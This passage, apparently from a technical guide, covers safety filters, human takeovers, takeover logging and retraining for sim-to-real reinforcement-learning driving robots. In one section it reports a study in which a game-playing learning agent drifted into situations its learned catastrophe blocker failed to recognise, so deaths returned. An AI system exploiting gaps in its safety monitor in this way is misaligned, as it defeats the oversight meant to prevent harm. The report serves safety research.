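Running the policy while a person drives exposes gross errors, such as a sharp turn whenever sunlight hits the floor. Compounding errors don't show up because the person keeps the robot in the middle of the corridor, so the copied policy that slowly drifted into the wall would probably pass. The same drives also test the safety filter with little extra effort, since most commands it would have blocked from a careful driver are false alarms.

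The number of runs, 29, is based on a safety limit of 0.1 crashes per episode. A robot that crashes in 10% of runs has just under a 5% chance (0.9²⁹) of completing all 29 without a crash. Takeovers must count as failures because the operator may have prevented a crash. At 0.3 m/s, an attentive operator can stop the robot within about 30 cm, including the reaction time and delay budgeted earlier.

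A new policy, new tyres or a moved camera can invalidate these results, so after any such change the robot should go back at least to the stage in which a person drives.

### Using, adapting or replacing the simulator policy

If the simulator policy passes these stages, the simplest choice is to leave it unchanged. A fixed policy doesn't explore, and the tests it has passed remain valid. But it stays as cautious as its training made it and can't adjust to worn tyres or a new floor.

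Adapting the policy on the robot can fix this, but the robot then has to measure its own reward and safety cost. Learning also involves trying actions that may turn out badly, and every update produces an untested policy.

Training from scratch on the physical robot avoids the sim-to-real gap, but the robot starts by driving more or less at random. That can work if crashes do little harm. In *FastRLAP* (Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues, 2023), a small radio-controlled car practised on real courses without human intervention. It recovered from collisions and learned to drive fast in under 20 minutes, although its policy had first trained on other driving data. A 45 kg delivery robot can't practise like that near people. It needs something to prevent crashes, such as the joystick corrections Peng and colleagues gave their robot in the corridor.

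For most small robots, it is probably best to try the simulator policy first and adapt it only if takeovers reveal a repeated weakness.

### The F1Tenth supervisor

Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, trained an F1Tenth car from nothing under a *supervisor*, a safety filter that uses a map of the track. Ten times a second, the policy receives 20 lidar distances and proposes a steering angle. The supervisor then does the following:

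1. It predicts the car's next position and heading from the present ones, the proposed angle and the car's speed.
2. It looks up the predicted state in a table of safe states. A state is safe if it is on the track and at least one steering angle leads from it to another safe state.
3. If the predicted state is in the table, the car carries out the policy's command. If not, the supervisor substitutes a command from a *pure pursuit* controller, a simple program that steers towards a point farther along the centre line.

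Each substitution ends the episode and gives the policy a reward of −1, the only reward it ever receives. The episode ends there because the car carries out a different action from the one the policy chose, and the learning program would otherwise attribute the result to the wrong action. The car keeps rolling, so nobody has to carry it back to the start.

### Computing the table of safe states

Control engineers call the set of safe states the *viability kernel*. Evans and colleagues divided the track into 2.5 cm squares, the car's heading into 41 directions and its steering into nine angles. One square metre of track therefore has 1,600 squares and, with 41 headings for each, 65,600 states.

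The program starts by treating every state on the track as safe. It then removes each state from which all nine steering angles lead off the track or to a state it has already removed. It repeats this until a pass removes nothing. The program does this before the drive, so the car only has to look up the result.

A small example uses a grid with four rows and five columns. At each step, the car moves one column to the right and either stays in its row or shifts by one row. It can't stop. Column 5 is a wall with a gap in row D, and the track beyond the gap is safe.

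| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | safe | removed in pass 2 | removed in pass 1 | wall |
| B | safe | safe | safe | removed in pass 1 | wall |
| C | safe | safe | safe | safe | wall |
| D | safe | safe | safe | safe | gap |

In the first pass, the program removes A4 and B4, because every move from them ends in the wall. C4 stays because the car can shift from there into the gap. In the second pass, it removes A3, which leads only to A4 and B4. The third pass removes nothing, because a car in A2 can still shift to B3, and the program stops. If the policy commands the car to go straight on from A2, the supervisor now rejects the command, although the wall is still three columns away.

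The table guarantees that a safe command exists, but the substitute command may not be safe. If the centre line ran along row B, a path-following program in B3 would drive on to B4 and then into the wall. Evans and colleagues rely on the centre line leading away from the edges of the track, which is reasonable on a track without obstacles. If there are obstacles, the supervisor should also check that the substitute is safe, or choose the safe command closest to the policy's.

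### Results on the car and in simulation

The physical car began with an untrained policy and completed two training laps at 2 m/s without a crash. This took about 800 steps, or 80 seconds of driving. The session lasted around ten minutes because the car stopped after every 20 steps to train. By the end, the policy rarely proposed an unsafe command.

Evans and colleagues switched off the supervisor and compared this car-trained policy with one trained for 30,000 steps in simulation. Both completed laps on the physical car. The car-trained policy took 32.5 seconds per lap, against 35.5 for the simulator-trained one, and steered far more smoothly. But the two policies had learned from different rewards, and the car-trained one was also faster in simulation (31.1 seconds against 32.8), so more than half of its lap-time advantage on the physical car was not due to the sim-to-real gap.

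They also trained policies on four simulated tracks, for 6,000 steps with the supervisor and 40,000 without it. On a scaled-down Monaco circuit, the policies trained with the supervisor completed 95% of test laps, against 70% for the others. The supervisor was off in these tests as well. The policies trained with it still crashed in about one lap in 20, which is a good reason to leave a filter on after training.

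### When the table is wrong

The supervisor needs a correct map, an accurate position, a constant speed and tyres that don't slip. Evans and colleagues' car estimates its position by matching lidar measurements to the map, and its motion model resets sideways slip to zero before every prediction.

The small grid shows what can go wrong. If somebody leaves a box in the gap, the table still lists C4 and D4 as safe, and the supervisor lets the car drive into the box. If the car is in B3 but its estimated position is C3, the supervisor lets it go straight on into B4, where it has no way out. A car that slips while shifting from B3 towards row C also ends up in B4. If a fresh battery makes the car cover two columns per step, it hits the wall from B3 whatever it does.

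An engineer can allow for such errors by accepting a command only if every plausible outcome is safe, but this can leave the car very little room to drive. If any attempt to change rows might fail, only row D of the grid remains safe, because a car in another row could fail to change rows every time it tries. It is more practical to shrink the free space by the expected position error. For an error of up to 10 cm, removing 10 cm from each side of a 2.5 m wide corridor leaves 2.3 m.

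A delivery robot has an advantage here because it can stop. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses this ability in its safety filter for a simulated car in Safety-Gymnasium. Standing still is known to be safe in that setting, so the filter can simulate what follows a command and check that the car comes to rest safely. At 1.5 m/s, the corridor robot needs just over a metre to finish one step and brake, so the filter would let it drive straight on only if that much space ahead is clear. The check can use live distance readings, so it can handle a box that isn't on the map. It doesn't cover places where stopping is dangerous, such as the middle of a street.

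### Later filters on small vehicles

Some newer filters replace the table with a neural network, which can also assess safety on tracks it wasn't trained on. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) trains such a network against simulated disturbances to allow for errors in the model. The researchers tested it with a deliberately poor driving program in simulated F1Tenth races. The program alone collided in about half of the trials, but with the filter it had no collisions in 50 trials on either kind of track. A small physical car with the filter then completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision, at an average of 1.07 m/s. Ten laps are too few to rule out occasional crashes, but the result is encouraging because the car needed no table for that track.

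*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) compares the driving of a physical Stretch 2, a wheeled indoor robot, with and without a filter. The robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 episodes in each condition. It collided in five episodes without the filter and in none with it. A mathematical check had proved the filter safe for 77.1% of possible inputs.

*Safe Robust Framework for Reinforcement Learning-based Control of Indoor Vehicles* (Lelkó and Németh, 2025) combined learned steering with a conventional controller on an F1Tenth-type car. The controller is designed to stay stable when something disturbs its input, which keeps the car from swinging out of control but doesn't by itself prevent it from hitting a box.

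A filter that only prevents crashes can leave a robot stuck. In 1,000 simulated F1Tenth races, *Winning a Won Game* (2026) found that such a filter kept the car safe in 98.2% of races, but the car made only one overtake per race. With a filter designed to get ahead and stay ahead, the car was about as safe, at 98.0%, and averaged 9.6 overtakes. A sidewalk robot could similarly get stuck behind a parked pram.

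The filter can also loosen as the policy improves. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025), a racing car learns on the track and must keep its heading within a permitted angle of the planned line. The permitted angle grows after each clean lap and shrinks after the car leaves the track. A run-off area gives the car's other safety software time to react before the car reaches a barrier.

### A person as the safety filter

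When no program can recognise danger reliably, a person can block dangerous actions instead. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this on Atari video games in *Trial without Error*. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a learning program play a slowed-down game and replaced every action that would have caused a "catastrophe", such as losing a life. The program received a penalty for each blocked action. The researchers then trained a second program, the *blocker*, to copy the person's decisions and take over from them.

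In Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were easy to recognise, the blocker prevented all of them. It failed in Road Runner, in which a coyote chases the player. Dying at the right moment let the player repeat an easy level and collect more points. After 16 million frames, the learning program learned to wait for the coyote in the top right corner, which looked unlike the blocker's training examples. Deaths rose almost to the level without blocking.

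Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's training data, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20 but not to zero. This matters for a driving robot because a learned blocker is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, and a policy that gets more reward in those situations will tend to end up in them.

The blocker also has to stay on. A program that was penalized but not blocked kept causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because it forgot how bad they were once it stopped experiencing them.

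Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour by multiplying the time per observation, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the blocker needs as examples. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. A program that had already learned to avoid catastrophes would attempt one only every 100,000 observations, so 120 examples would take 110 days. They estimate that Montezuma's Revenge, a harder game, would take more than a year.

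A policy trained in a simulator has the same problem, because it makes few mistakes to learn from. If a delivery robot drives at 1.5 m/s and needs one takeover per kilometre, collecting 120 examples takes 22 hours of driving. At one takeover per five kilometres, it takes 111 hours. The person also has to react in time, and delay makes this harder for a remote operator than it is in a slowed-down game. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a program to decide when to step in, what to do and when to hand control back, but still keeps human takeover as a backstop.

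The self-driving company Wayve used a human safety driver to train a full-size car. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) put an untrained policy in a 500 kg Renault Twizy on a 250 m stretch of private road. The reward was the distance driven before the safety driver stepped in. An episode ended when the driver took control or the car exceeded 10 km/h, and the driver then returned the car to the middle of the road. If an episode ended for another reason, such as to let another car use the road, the driver could exclude it from training.

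The best policy learned to follow the whole road in 11 episodes and 15 minutes. It had driven only 195.5 m by then, which takes about 70 seconds at 10 km/h, so computing and resetting took most of the time. Another version, which used the camera's pixels without compressing them first, needed 35 episodes and 37 minutes. Driving straight ahead at a constant speed required 11 interventions on the same road, so the task wasn't trivial.

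The experiment took little human labour, but its task was also small. Kendall and colleagues tested the car on the road it had trained on and reported the best run of each version. They also point out that the reward becomes less informative as the policy improves, because the driver steps in less often.

### Continual adaptation with a safety cost

Josifovski and colleagues' method for adapting a policy after transfer starts from one trained under domain randomisation. On the robot, it keeps improving reward and safety, but with the safety limit cut to a tenth of its value in the simulator. It also discourages changes to the parts of the policy that mattered most in simulation. The training program adds a penalty to its objective,

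(k/2) × the sum of Fᵢ(wᵢ − vᵢ)² over all weights i,

where wᵢ is a weight in the policy's network, vᵢ is its value after simulation, Fᵢ measures how strongly it affected the policy's actions there, and k sets the size of the penalty. With k = 1, changing a weight by 0.2 costs 0.2 if its importance is 10, but only 0.002 if its importance is 0.1. The policy can therefore adjust to the robot without forgetting how to handle other conditions.

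The physical experiments used a robot arm. When the program improved only the reward, the arm learned to move faster, overshot its target and hit its safety limits. Adding the safety cost prevented this on average. Without the penalty on changes, the policy adapted faster to the current target but did worse on the others. In a grasping task, adaptation raised the success rate from 20% to 60% and eliminated collisions. The results come from five runs, so the difference may be as small as two grasps.

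The idea should apply to a car whose tyres wear down, but the method assumes that real-world changes stay within the range covered in simulation, and it cannot detect when they don't.

### Guarantees while the robot learns

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a robot can learn after simulator training without exceeding its safety limit. The method, SOOPER, keeps a cautious policy from the simulator as a fallback while a new policy learns. At each step, the program adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the new policy's proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total is below the limit, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it follows the cautious policy.

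Suppose the limit is 0.1, the cost so far is 0.02 and the predicted future cost is 0.05. On familiar carpet, the program adds 0.01 for its uncertainty about how the robot will move. The total is 0.08, so the new policy drives. On an unfamiliar floor, the program might add 0.06 instead. The total is then 0.13, so the cautious policy takes over. As the robot gathers data, the uncertainty shrinks and the new policy drives more often.

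The theorem states that, with high probability, the expected safety cost stays within the limit in every episode of learning. A second result limits the total reward lost over N episodes of learning to a multiple of Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ measures how much the data can reveal about the robot's motion. If Γ grows slowly enough, the average reward lost per episode approaches zero.

The main assumptions are that the cautious policy really is safe on the robot and that the program's error estimates contain the truth. The proof also needs a very large allowance for uncertainty. It multiplies the uncertainty at each step by

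C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β/σ,

where C is at least the highest cost per step, n is the number of variables that describe the robot's state, β is the width of the error estimates and σ is the random noise in the robot's motion. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 1 and σ = 0.1, the multiplier is 2,970. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add about 3 to the cost at each step, 30 times a limit of 0.1, and the cautious policy would do nearly all the driving. A useful version probably needs a smaller multiplier, which the proof doesn't cover.

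The experiments are therefore at least as important as the theorem. Wendl and colleagues trained a fast remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within the limit throughout learning. This is strong evidence for a small car, but it comes from a single task in a room with motion capture.

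A robot can also avoid learning while it drives. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) train each new policy in simulation and test it on recordings of the current, safe policy before it controls the robot. If the current policy swerves with probability 0.2 in some situation and the new one with probability 0.4, a recorded swerve and the costs that follow it count double. The new policy may drive only once a cautious upper estimate of its cost is below the limit.

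The ratios multiply from step to step. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 50 steps gives a recording a weight of 117, so a few recordings can dominate the estimate. The method therefore works best when the new policy stays close to the old one. A poor simulator makes the test take longer but doesn't weaken the guarantee. To make the guarantee cover any number of updates, Tangri and Calliess divide the permitted chance of ever approving an unsafe policy, say 5%, among them, giving the first update a half, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and so on.

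The method has so far been tested only on simulated benchmarks. It suits a delivery robot in one respect, because the current policy produces the recordings during ordinary deliveries. But a run that includes a takeover doesn't fit the calculation, since the operator's commands come from neither policy.

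## Recording human takeovers

A run with a takeover contains commands from two drivers, the policy and the operator. Unless the log records which one gave each command, engineers can't use the run to judge the policy or retrain it.

### One row per control step

Every 0.2 seconds, Peng and colleagues' training program stores the observation, the policy action, any human action, a yes-or-no mark for a takeover, and the next observation. That is close to the minimum. Their robot carried out either driver's command unchanged, but a safety filter, a speed cap or a steering ramp can alter commands, so a robot with any of these should also log the command it carried out. Here is a fuller record:

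| Field | What engineers lose without it |
|---|---|
| Observation | What the policy was responding to |
| Policy action | The mistake that the operator corrected |
| Human action | The correction |
| Who had control | The difference between the policy's driving and the operator's |
| Command carried out | The effect of filters, caps and ramps, so a crash that the filter prevented looks like good driving |
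| Next observation | The result of the command |
| Times of the picture, the commands and the movement | The order of cause and effect |
| Software and policy version | Which policy made the mistake, and whether a later version has fixed it |

The next observation is usually in the next row, so a row can store a reference to it instead of a copy. Each row still needs a step number, because without one, a lost row makes observations 0.4 seconds apart look only 0.2 seconds apart.

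In a survey of robot learning (*Physical AI*, 2026), Gao, Gautam and colleagues advise keeping commands separate from measured motion and marking missing data. If the command is 1 m/s and the measured wheel speed is 0, the robot is stuck, but if a failed wheel sensor is also recorded as 0, a moving robot will look stuck too.

A program may stop running the policy when the operator takes control, which loses the actions the policy would have proposed. The policy should keep running during the takeover, even though the robot doesn't execute its actions, because they help show why the operator stepped in. For example, if the operator steers left at 20° per second while the policy proposes 20° per second to the right, the operator is correcting a serious mistake. If the policy proposes 18° per second to the left, the operator probably had another reason to step in.

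Engineers can sometimes recover a missing policy action by running the same policy version on the stored observations, but only if they have the exact inputs and the policy involves no randomness. Compressed video may not be exact enough. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested five camera-based driving models and found that image compression changed every model's planned path. The most sensitive model responded roughly 20 times as strongly as the least sensitive.

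### One record per takeover

Each takeover also needs its own record, with its start and end, the trigger, the operator's reason for taking over, the outcome, and the length of the autonomous stretches before and after. The trigger is the event that switched control, such as a joystick movement or a press of the stop button.

Huang and colleagues' log of seven takeovers on a full-size van, which drove at about 1.5 m/s, is a good model. It lists how the safety driver took over, how long the computer had been driving, the speed, the van's distance from the planned path, and the age of the image used for the plan. A rater who watched without knowing which of two control programs was running attributed four takeovers to bad plans, two to outside events and one to an out-of-date command. The image was 2.45 seconds old in the takeover attributed to an out-of-date command, but images were about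 as old in some of the others, so image age alone wasn't enough to identify the cause.

The start of a takeover needs a fixed rule, or small joystick movements will be counted inconsistently. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* counts a driver's response only if the steering changes by at least 2° or the brake signal reaches 0.10, for at least 100 ms. A small robot could use its joystick's dead zone as a similar threshold. For the end of a takeover, the log should record both when the operator lets go and when the policy resumes, since the robot may stand still in between.

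In their survey, Gao and colleagues recommend dividing a run into autonomous, takeover and resumed segments. A run completed with help counts as assisted, even if the policy drives the last part. For example, if the corridor robot drives 12 m alone, the operator steers for 3 m, and the policy drives the last 5 m to the end, the run is an assisted success.

The survey also recommends separate labels for whether the record is intact, how the task ended and who had control. A frozen camera and a collision can both end a run early, but only the collision is evidence about the driving. If the operator was steering at the time, the collision isn't evidence about the policy's driving.

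Some steering within a takeover is more useful than the rest. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on a humanoid robot, separates an adaptation stage, when operators often hesitate or pull the robot's hand back, from the recovery that follows. It also cuts out the pause while the operator gets ready. Joystick steering should need less adaptation, but marking the first steady command would let engineers leave out the hesitation later. They should keep the pause in the original log, because people near a delivery robot keep moving during it.

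### Matching commands to pictures

In the earlier delay budget, transmitting the video and the command took a total of 0.2 seconds and the operator took 0.7 seconds to react, so a command reaches the robot 0.9 seconds after a mistake appears in front of the camera. At five steps a second, that is 4.5 steps, so the mistake that caused the takeover is four or five rows above the takeover's first row.

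In the invented log below, the robot drives at 1 m/s and makes every turn at 30° per second. Sunlight makes the policy turn the robot right at step 1, and the turn is visible in the picture from step 2. The operator's first command arrives at 1.1 seconds, so the policy has control through step 6 and the operator takes over at step 7.

| Step | Time | Gap to right wall | Policy action | Human action before alignment | Human action after alignment |
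|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 s | 60 cm | Right | None | None |
| 2 | 0.2 s | 59 cm | Right | None | Left (from step 7) |
| 3 | 0.4 s | 56 cm | Right | None | Left (from step 8) |
| 4 | 0.6 s | 51 cm | Right | None | Left (from step 9) |
| 5 | 0.8 s | 43 cm | Straight | None | Left (from step 10) |
| 6 | 1.0 s | 35 cm | Straight | None | From step 11 |
| 7 | 1.2 s | 27 cm | Left | Left | From step 12 |
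| 8 | 1.4 s | 20 cm | Left | Left | From step 13 |
| 9 | 1.6 s | 15 cm | Left | Left | From step 14 |
| 10 | 1.8 s | 12 cm | Left | Left | From step 15 |

Before alignment, the policy and the operator never disagree. The operator seems to approve of the policy's right turns and to take over just as the policy corrects itself. After alignment, they disagree in steps 2 to 5, when the mistake happened.

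The operator was responding to the picture on the screen, which was older than the one the robot's camera took when the command arrived. A policy that copied the unaligned log would learn to turn left 27 cm from the wall, rather than at 59 cm as in the aligned log, where there is still plenty of room.

Shifting every command by five steps is a simplification. The robot can measure the 0.2 seconds of video and command delay exactly, using the picture stamps returned with each command. The 0.7 seconds of reaction time is an estimate, and the actual time is probably shorter once the operator is steering. An experienced operator may also steer for where the robot will be when the command arrives, which makes the full shift too large. It therefore makes sense to keep the original times, store the aligned action in an extra column, and leave doubtful pairs out of training.

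Operators also step in late because they are distracted or hope the policy will recover, as Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, point out. People are poor at estimating such delays in seconds, so they asked operators to choose from four levels:

1. The policy has made a minor mistake.
2. The mistake will lead to a crash within ten steps, or the vehicle has slowed down a lot or missed a clear opportunity.
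3. Only immediate action can prevent a crash.
4. The vehicle has already crashed, or the operator can't prevent it.

The operator can assign the level after the drive. In a simulated highway test, Zhu and colleagues trained one policy with these labels and another with rough preset ones. With the operators' labels, 34% of runs ended in a crash or a serious road departure, compared with 58% with the preset labels. The result depends on their training method, but it suggests that spending a few seconds labelling each takeover is worthwhile.

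### What a takeover can mean

An operator may take over because of danger or for reasons that reveal little about the policy. The signs in this table are examples, and a single takeover can have several reasons.

| Reason | Typical sign in the log | What it suggests about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Hard braking or steering near an obstacle | A recent action was probably wrong |
| Stalling | Almost no progress for several seconds | The problem may lie in a whole stretch of driving |
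| Impatience | The robot is slow but still moving | The policy may only be more cautious than the operator |
| Habit | The operator always takes over at the same doorway | Very little |
| Test | The takeover was on the day's schedule | Nothing |
| Network fault | Missing commands, then a safe stop | Nothing about its driving |

Stalled robots may prompt more human takeovers than the usual picture of a last-second rescue suggests. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot that handled objects, over about 200,000 logged steps. A separately trained program estimated how good each action was and how close the robot was to success. The robot's individual actions were about equally good whether or not a person stepped in, but takeovers tended to follow periods when the robot had stopped making progress or was losing ground.

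If that also holds for driving, a program that labels the last action before each takeover as the mistake will often label the wrong one. But a robot that handles objects can usually wait, so danger probably accounts for a larger share of takeovers on a sidewalk.

Operators also differ in when they step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people recordings of a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. Participants could step in once per run by giving the robot a point to drive to. Novices stepped in earlier than more experienced people, often because the robot had stopped or was close to a wall. The robot did not explore a measurably larger area after novices stepped in than it did alone. On one of the four maps, it did better without human help.

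A takeover therefore doesn't prove that the policy made a mistake. The study had only five experienced operators and didn't involve steering, but it is a good reason to log a code for each operator. Engineers can then check whether a rise in takeovers comes from a new policy or a new operator.

The easiest way to collect reasons for takeovers is a short menu that appears once the robot has stopped or is driving safely again. The menu should include "don't know", since a forced choice produces false reasons. A second person can review a sample of the videos without knowing the policy version, as in the van tests.

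Technical faults need codes too. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* had usable data from only 33 of 54 planned trials because of equipment problems. The researchers hadn't kept a record of the fault type for every interruption, so they couldn't show that the interruptions were unrelated to the condition they were testing. On a delivery robot, a new policy could overload the computer and break the video link. Without fault codes, engineers might dismiss the extra stops as random network problems.

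### When the operator does nothing

A step without a takeover isn't always one the operator approved. Peng and colleagues make the milder assumption that such actions are acceptable to the person, and their program doesn't copy them. That seems reasonable for a 15-minute session in which somebody watches a single robot. It is a much weaker assumption for a long shift, since the operator may have been watching another robot or not paying attention.

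Even an attentive operator may delay a takeover on purpose. One participant in the study by Jiang and colleagues waited 10 to 20 seconds when a robot got stuck because it sometimes freed itself. At five steps a second, that wait would add 50 to 100 rows of the robot being stuck to the "approved" data.

An operator may also wait because the procedure requires it. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) sets out a procedure in which the operator takes over fully for the first three to five episodes, then lets the robot explore alone after a severe deviation. If the robot fails five episodes in a row, the operator controls it for the whole next episode. Under these rules, whether the operator takes over reveals little about their opinion of the robot's behavior.

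Zhu and colleagues also tested a program that treats steps without a takeover as good, leaving out the 30 steps before each takeover. On the simulated highway, all of its test runs ended in a crash or a serious road departure, compared with 85% for a program that only copied the operator's commands. In simulations of a roundabout and an intersection, it failed in these ways slightly less often than the copying program. Treating the absence of a takeover as approval is therefore sometimes harmful when takeovers come late.

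A log can at least separate watched driving from unwatched driving. The operator's computer can record whether the video was on the screen and how many robots the operator was responsible for, and it can occasionally prompt the operator to press a button to confirm they are watching. Engineers could then label steps without a takeover as "watched", "unwatched" or "unknown". The last second or two before a takeover shouldn't count as approved, even if it was watched, because the operator may already have been reacting.

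### Clocks and storage

It is best to log events by the robot's clock, synchronise the operator's clock to it, and store any remaining difference between the two. The log should also record when the camera took each picture. One model on Huang and colleagues' van used three cameras, and the last of the three pictures typically arrived 0.63 seconds after the camera took it. A log of arrival times would place that picture about three control steps too late.

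Calculating times from frame numbers is also risky. The van's front camera delivered 29.9 frames per second, so times calculated at 30 would be off by 2 seconds, or ten control steps, after ten minutes.

Raw images take up a lot of space. The estimates below are for Peng and colleagues' camera, which produces 1280-by-720-pixel images 30 times a second, and for their policy's 84-by-84-pixel inputs. They assume three bytes per colour pixel and two per depth value.

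| Data | Storage per hour |
|---|---|
| Raw colour images, 30 a second | 299 GB |
| Raw colour images, 5 a second | 50 GB |
| Compressed colour video at 4 megabits per second | 1.8 GB |
| The policy's colour and depth inputs, 5 a second | 0.6 GB |
| Commands, times and labels, 200 bytes per step | 0.004 GB |

For most robots, it is probably best to store the policy's inputs without loss, along with the compressed video that the operator saw. Together they take about 2.4 GB an hour. The small input images let engineers rerun the policy exactly, while the video lets them judge the takeover and train a later policy that needs more detail. The robot should store each image only once, even if the policy uses it in five successive observations.

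### Test data and bystanders

Engineers need to set aside some recordings to test a retrained policy, but picking individual pictures at random makes a poor test. A robot that moves at 1 m/s and records five pictures a second takes one every 20 cm. If engineers randomly pick 20% of the pictures for testing, about 96% of those have a direct neighbour in the training data, so the test mostly measures whether the policy has memorised the corridor.

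It is better to set aside whole places and whole days for testing. Engineers could train on recordings from Monday to Thursday in two corridors, then test on Friday in the same corridors and in a third one. The Friday recordings test the policy under different light and at a different battery level, and the third corridor tests it in a new place. All the rows from one takeover belong in the same set, either training or test.

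Huang and colleagues set aside for testing the only trip that included streets no other trip covered. Retraining reduced the model's average position error on that trip by 0.24 to 0.27 m. The reduction was only 0.18 to 0.20 m for pictures taken more than 30 m from any training position, so nearby training data may have made the gain look larger. The test results were still too optimistic, because the retrained model then drifted to the right on the real road and the driver had to take over in both trips.

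Sidewalk recordings also include people who never agreed to take part. With a camera that has a 70° field of view, a face 15 cm wide and 2 m away is about 69 pixels wide in the full image but only four or five in the 84-pixel version. The policy's inputs are therefore much less sensitive than the video, so it makes sense to keep the inputs longer.

Huang and colleagues blurred people, signs and vehicle markings in a published picture. A delivery company can blur these details in its video before the video leaves its computers, restrict access to the originals and delete them after a fixed period. Automatic blurring misses some faces, and clothes or a front door can still identify someone. Blurring also changes the training data, so engineers should check that a policy trained on blurred faces still stops for people whose faces are clear.

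### Log formats in open tools

Research software often stores takeovers in the form that suits its training method. Peng and colleagues' program keeps takeover steps in one store and all other steps in another. According to *UniIntervene++*, HIL-SERL, a system that trains robots with human corrections, puts corrections in both its demonstration store and its general experience store. Engineers who export data from HIL-SERL therefore need a unique number for each step to avoid counting corrections twice.

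LeRobot, an open set of robot-learning tools, has a data format designed for sharing. Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0* describes it as a standard format for sensor signals, video from several cameras and descriptive data. It stores numbers in tables in the Parquet file format. According to the documentation for Ray, a data-processing tool that reads the format, camera pictures can be stored as MP4 video or as encoded images inside the tables. Encoded images suit the policy's inputs if the engineer chooses a lossless image type, and MP4 suits the operator's video.

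Hugging Face's *Human-In-the-Loop Data Collection* explains how to record corrections alongside autonomous segments. But the standard columns listed in *LeRobot Dataset v3*, a set of study notes, cover only the row, episode, picture and task numbers and a time. An engineer has to make sure that extra columns hold the policy action, the human action, the command carried out and who had control. Measured times also need their own column, because the standard time is the picture number divided by the nominal frame rate, which causes the 2-second error described above.

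OpenTau, another open toolkit, uses the same family of formats and can combine values recorded at different times. For example, it could pair each picture with the human action from five steps later, but a fixed offset is only correct if the delay is constant. OpenTau reads version 3.0 of the format but writes the older version 2.1, so teams should check the version before exchanging data.

| Format | Strength | Weakness for takeovers |
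|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' two stores | Policy and human actions side by side | The basic record has no times, reasons or versions |
| LeRobot 3.0 | Easy to share, with room for extra columns | No standard column for who had control, and only nominal times |
| OpenTau | Can pair values from different moments | Writes an older version than it can read |
| Separate streams, each with its own times | Keeps the original timing | Needs conversion before training |

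Huang and colleagues recorded separate streams on the van for the camera pictures, the position (100 times a second), every plan with its time stamps, and the controller's log. For a small robot, the safest approach is probably to record this way and convert a copy to LeRobot's format for training. If the alignment turns out to be wrong, engineers can redo the conversion from the original streams.

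## Retraining the policy on takeovers

The oldest methods of retraining a policy on takeovers use only the operator's commands. Later methods also use the commands the policy proposed and the driving that led up to the takeover.

### Copying the operator

HG-DAgger (2019) is behaviour cloning with data from operator takeovers. The policy drives, the operator takes over when they think it necessary, and the training program adds the takeover steps to its dataset. It then adjusts the policy to reduce the loss −log π(a_h | s), where π(a_h | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the human action a_h in situation s. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the loss from 2.3 to 0.7.

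The advantage is that the policy itself drives to unfamiliar places, such as 44 cm off centre in the corridor, and the operator shows it the way back. According to Peng and colleagues, the developers tested the method with a vehicle on a straight road, and the input was the vehicle's position and speed instead of images.

However, the takeover steps may be too few to have much effect. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, tested HG-DAgger in MetaDrive, using an hour of good human driving as well as takeovers. The policy reached its destination in only 4% of test drives on unfamiliar maps. They attribute this to the equal weighting of all steps, which gave the takeovers too little influence compared with ordinary driving.

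Intervention-weighted regression (2020) gives the takeovers more weight. If they make up 5% of the log but half of every training batch, each takeover step counts 19 times as much as any other step. In the same comparison, this method succeeded in 64% of test drives. Li and colleagues ran each of the two methods only once, with one person, but such a large gap probably isn't just luck.

Expert Intervention Learning (2020) also treats the interrupted action as bad and lowers its value, so that the policy avoids it. Actions that the operator let pass count as acceptable, except those shortly before a takeover. The engineer has to decide how long before a takeover an action becomes suspect, and Peng and colleagues note that this setting needs careful tuning. The developers tested the method on a small racing robot on a rectangular track.

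### Learning values without a reward

Li and colleagues' method, HACO, learns Q-values without a reward. At each takeover step, it raises the Q-value of the human's action and lowers that of the policy's. It then spreads these values to other steps, and the policy learns to prefer actions with high values.

HACO also gives the policy a cost when the human takes over. On the first step of each takeover, it treats the policy's action and the human's action as arrows and sets the cost to 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. For example, if each action lists steering and then acceleration, a policy action of (0.5, 0.5) and a human action of (−0.5, −0.5) point in opposite directions, so the cost is 2. If the policy action is instead (−0.4, −0.6), the two nearly agree and the cost is 0.02.

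This cost needs a small change for a delivery robot whose actions are a forward speed and a turning speed. If the policy drives straight at 1 m/s and the operator slows the robot to 0.3 m/s, both action vectors point the same way and the cost is 0, although the operator may have prevented a collision. Measuring forward speed relative to a middle value, such as 0.65 m/s, makes the vectors point in opposite directions.

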